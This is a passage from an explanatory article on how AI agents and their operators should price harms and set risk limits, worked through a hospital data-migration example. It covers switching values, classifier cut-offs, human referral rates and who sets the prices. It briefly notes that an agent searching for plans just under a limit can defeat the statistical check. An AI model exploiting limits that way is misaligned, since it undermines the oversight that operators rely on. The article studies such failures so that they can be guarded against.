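*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, calls such a price a switching value and requires analysts to calculate switching values for the option they recommend. If the plausible range for a price is entirely on one side of the switching value, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. Here the range of $1 to $1,000 includes both switching values, so an agent that compares only totals should refer the choice to a person.

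That person doesn't know the right price either, but can ask how much a wrong choice would cost. The table shows how much more each route costs per move than the cheapest one, at a 1% chance of failure.

| True harm per record | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2,330 | $0 | $4,708 |
| $5 | $0 | $870 | $978 |
| $1,000 | $347,272 | $1,144,142 | $0 |

Picking C wastes $4,708 per move if records turn out to be worth only $1, while picking B costs the hospital over $1.1 million per move if they are worth $1,000. C is therefore safer unless the hospital has a strong reason to think the records are nearly worthless to anyone who might read them.

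With the limits in place, the price of a record no longer affects which route the agent selects. It only determines whether route C is within the cap, and C stays within it up to about $48 a record. The choice now depends on the limits, so the hospital should test those too. If it raised the limit on deaths to 0.02, route A would pass and have the lowest total at $5 a record. Route A would also pass if the risk to each patient were 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and the hospital can't rule that out. An agent should tell a person when a small change to a limit, or to the estimate checked against it, would change the result.

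Too many such referrals would overwhelm the reviewers. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, a simple system ranked actions by the probability of failure times the harm a failure would do, and gave the highest-ranked ones the strongest available safeguard. It sent 12.6% of actions to people, and 5.8% of jobs had a seriously harmful failure. The full system, which also considered the cost of each safeguard, sent 8.7% of actions to people, but 7.0% of jobs had such a failure. Which system is better depends on how much reviewers' time is worth compared with preventing the extra failures.

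In the same simulation, requiring extra checks once a job had used up its risk budget raised harmful failures to 11.8% for an equal amount of computing. The system used checks on low-risk actions late in the job, which left fewer for dangerous ones. A running risk budget is still useful for stopping an agent, but it is a poor way to decide which actions a person should review.

### Limits based on too few cases

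Operators often set a limit by choosing the loosest one that would have worked on past cases. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) shows how unreliable this is. The paper tests models that score each item, for example by the probability that a message contains an attack. The software allows items that score below a cut-off and blocks the rest. The aim is to allow as many harmless items as possible while keeping harmful ones within a budget, such as 5% of the items allowed.

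They chose cut-offs in three ways, then tested them on new cases. The methods that needed data used 250 to 1,051 labelled cases.

| How they chose the cut-off | Share of results over budget |
|---|---|
| Treat the model's score as a true probability | 42.0% |
| Take the most useful cut-off whose observed errors fit the budget | 51.7% |
| Require statistical evidence that the true error rate fits the budget | 7.8% |

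Using observed errors failed about half the time because this method looks for a cut-off right at the edge of the budget, where the true rate is about as likely to be above the budget as below it. Most of these failures were small, and the average excess across all results was 1.2 percentage points. Trusting the scores failed slightly less often but much more badly, and in one case exceeded a 5% budget by 73 percentage points.

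The statistical test is safer partly because often no cut-off passes it. With a 5% budget, a cut-off passed in only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset. In the others, the software would have to block everything.

The test also needs a minimum number of cases. If n cases contain no errors, the chance of such a clean record when the true error rate is α is (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep that chance at or below δ, the operator needs

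n ≥ ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − α)

With δ = 10%, this is 45 cases for a 5% error rate. The hospital would need 230 moves without a failure to support its estimate of a 1% failure rate. To show that at most 0.02% of moves end in a death, its estimate for route A, it would need about 11,500 moves without a death.

A hospital can estimate the risk in parts rather than wait for patient deaths to provide that evidence. It can test how often a move fails, count how many doses patients miss during an outage, and take the danger of a missed dose from medical research. Each part has its own error, which is a reason to set the limit on deaths lower than if the hospital knew the risk exactly.

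Even the statistical test assumes that future cases resemble past ones. An agent that searches for plans just under the limit can make this assumption false, so the hospital should repeat the test on plans the agent has chosen.

### Checking predictions against results

The hospital should record the predicted harm of each action and later compare it with what happened. The Green Book tells public bodies to measure their average past forecast error and adjust new estimates to match, because people tend to underestimate costs. If past outages cost 1.5 times as much as predicted, the hospital should multiply new outage estimates by 1.5. Route C's total would then be $1,131,800, which is over the cap. An underestimate of just over 31% would be enough to block the only route that met the limits.

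Such corrections work best when results arrive quickly. Besanson's system predicts the cost of an action, logs the actual cost and updates its predictions. In tests, most of the avoidable error disappeared within about 20 observations. Besanson also found that a safety margin based on a bell curve covered only 92% of actual costs when it should have covered 95%. A margin taken directly from past errors covered 95.2%. Computing costs are known right after each action, but a patient may not discover for years that somebody misused a leaked record. In the meantime, the hospital can at least check early signs, such as how many people opened an exposed file.

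Predictions and results also have to measure the same thing. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) asked panels of AI models to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. The background material gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do, which makes the average over all attacks $165,000. With the original wording, four of the five members of each panel based their estimates on $165,000. When the researchers clarified the wording, none did. The hospital could easily make a similar mistake with deaths. Route A has 0.02 expected deaths per failure but only 0.0002 per move, so a reviewer who mixed up the two would be wrong by a factor of 100.

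### Who sets the prices

The people who set prices and limits should not benefit from a particular result. If the hospital judges its IT manager by outage costs, the manager has a reason to price records below $3.91, because route B, which has the cheapest outage, would then have the lowest total. The privacy office and a panel of patients are better placed to set that price, and should do so before anyone knows which routes are available.

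The agent shouldn't set the prices either. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six language models sums from €0.10 to €1,000 to put up with inconveniences such as waiting or pain. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek models accepted modest payments, while Claude and GPT-4o required much more for the same discomfort. Newer models may give different answers, which is also a problem because the hospital's price for a patient's privacy would change whenever it changed models. Labels that mark tools as risky need the same care as prices. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes penalising agents for using tools with such labels, and notes that the source of the labels matters as much as the rule that uses them.

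The prices implied by past decisions can show whether staff or agents are following the official prices. If one decision implies that a record is worth at most $8 and another implies that a similar record is worth at least $12, someone should find out why.

An operator can also give an agent hypothetical choices before using it. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses language models' choices to estimate what they would pay for features such as a higher floor. Changing the currency from Hong Kong to US dollars left most results similar, but in one run a model seemed to prefer lower floors. The hospital should therefore repeat such a test with different wordings before relying on one odd price.

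Whoever approves an action should see the list of harms as well as the total. The Green Book says that no single measure is enough to judge an option. It recommends a summary table with the harms that nobody could price, the groups affected and the main uncertainties. For route C, the hospital's summary could be:

| Item | Route C, if the move fails |
|---|---|
| Total | $781,800, or about $762,000 to $5.8 million for prices of $1 to $1,000 a record |
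| Harms | 0.004 expected deaths, 5,000 records exposed, $700,000 outage |
| Who bears them | Hospital $700,000, patients $81,800 |
| Not priced | Injuries, loss of trust |
| What would change the choice | Raising the limit on deaths to 0.02 |

Prices and limits also need revising as incomes rise, courts make new awards and agents get new tools. Revising them on a fixed schedule, such as once a year, is better than doing so whenever a limit blocks something useful, because revisions made for that reason will only ever loosen the limits. A serious accident is a good reason to revise them sooner. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping numbered versions of thresholds and policies, which would let the hospital check later which prices an agent used.

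### What the combined rule does not solve

Someone still has to set the limits. The hospital's choice between A and C depends on whether it accepts 0.01 or 0.02 expected deaths per failure, and the combined rule cannot determine which limit is right. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out who has the authority to set an AI system's objectives, or how the people affected could contest them. A hospital can consult its patients, but it will have to choose a number even if they disagree.

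Harms below the limits can still be underpriced. If a record is priced at $5 but the harm is actually $50, the 50,000 records that the limit allows use only $250,000 of the cap, while the harm totals $2.5 million.

Like separate limits, the rule can't block a harm that nobody has included, such as injuries in the hospital's case. *MetaAct* (2026) describes the same limitation in its own system, which learns rules for blocking an agent's actions. The system can guarantee only that the agent obeys the rules it contains.
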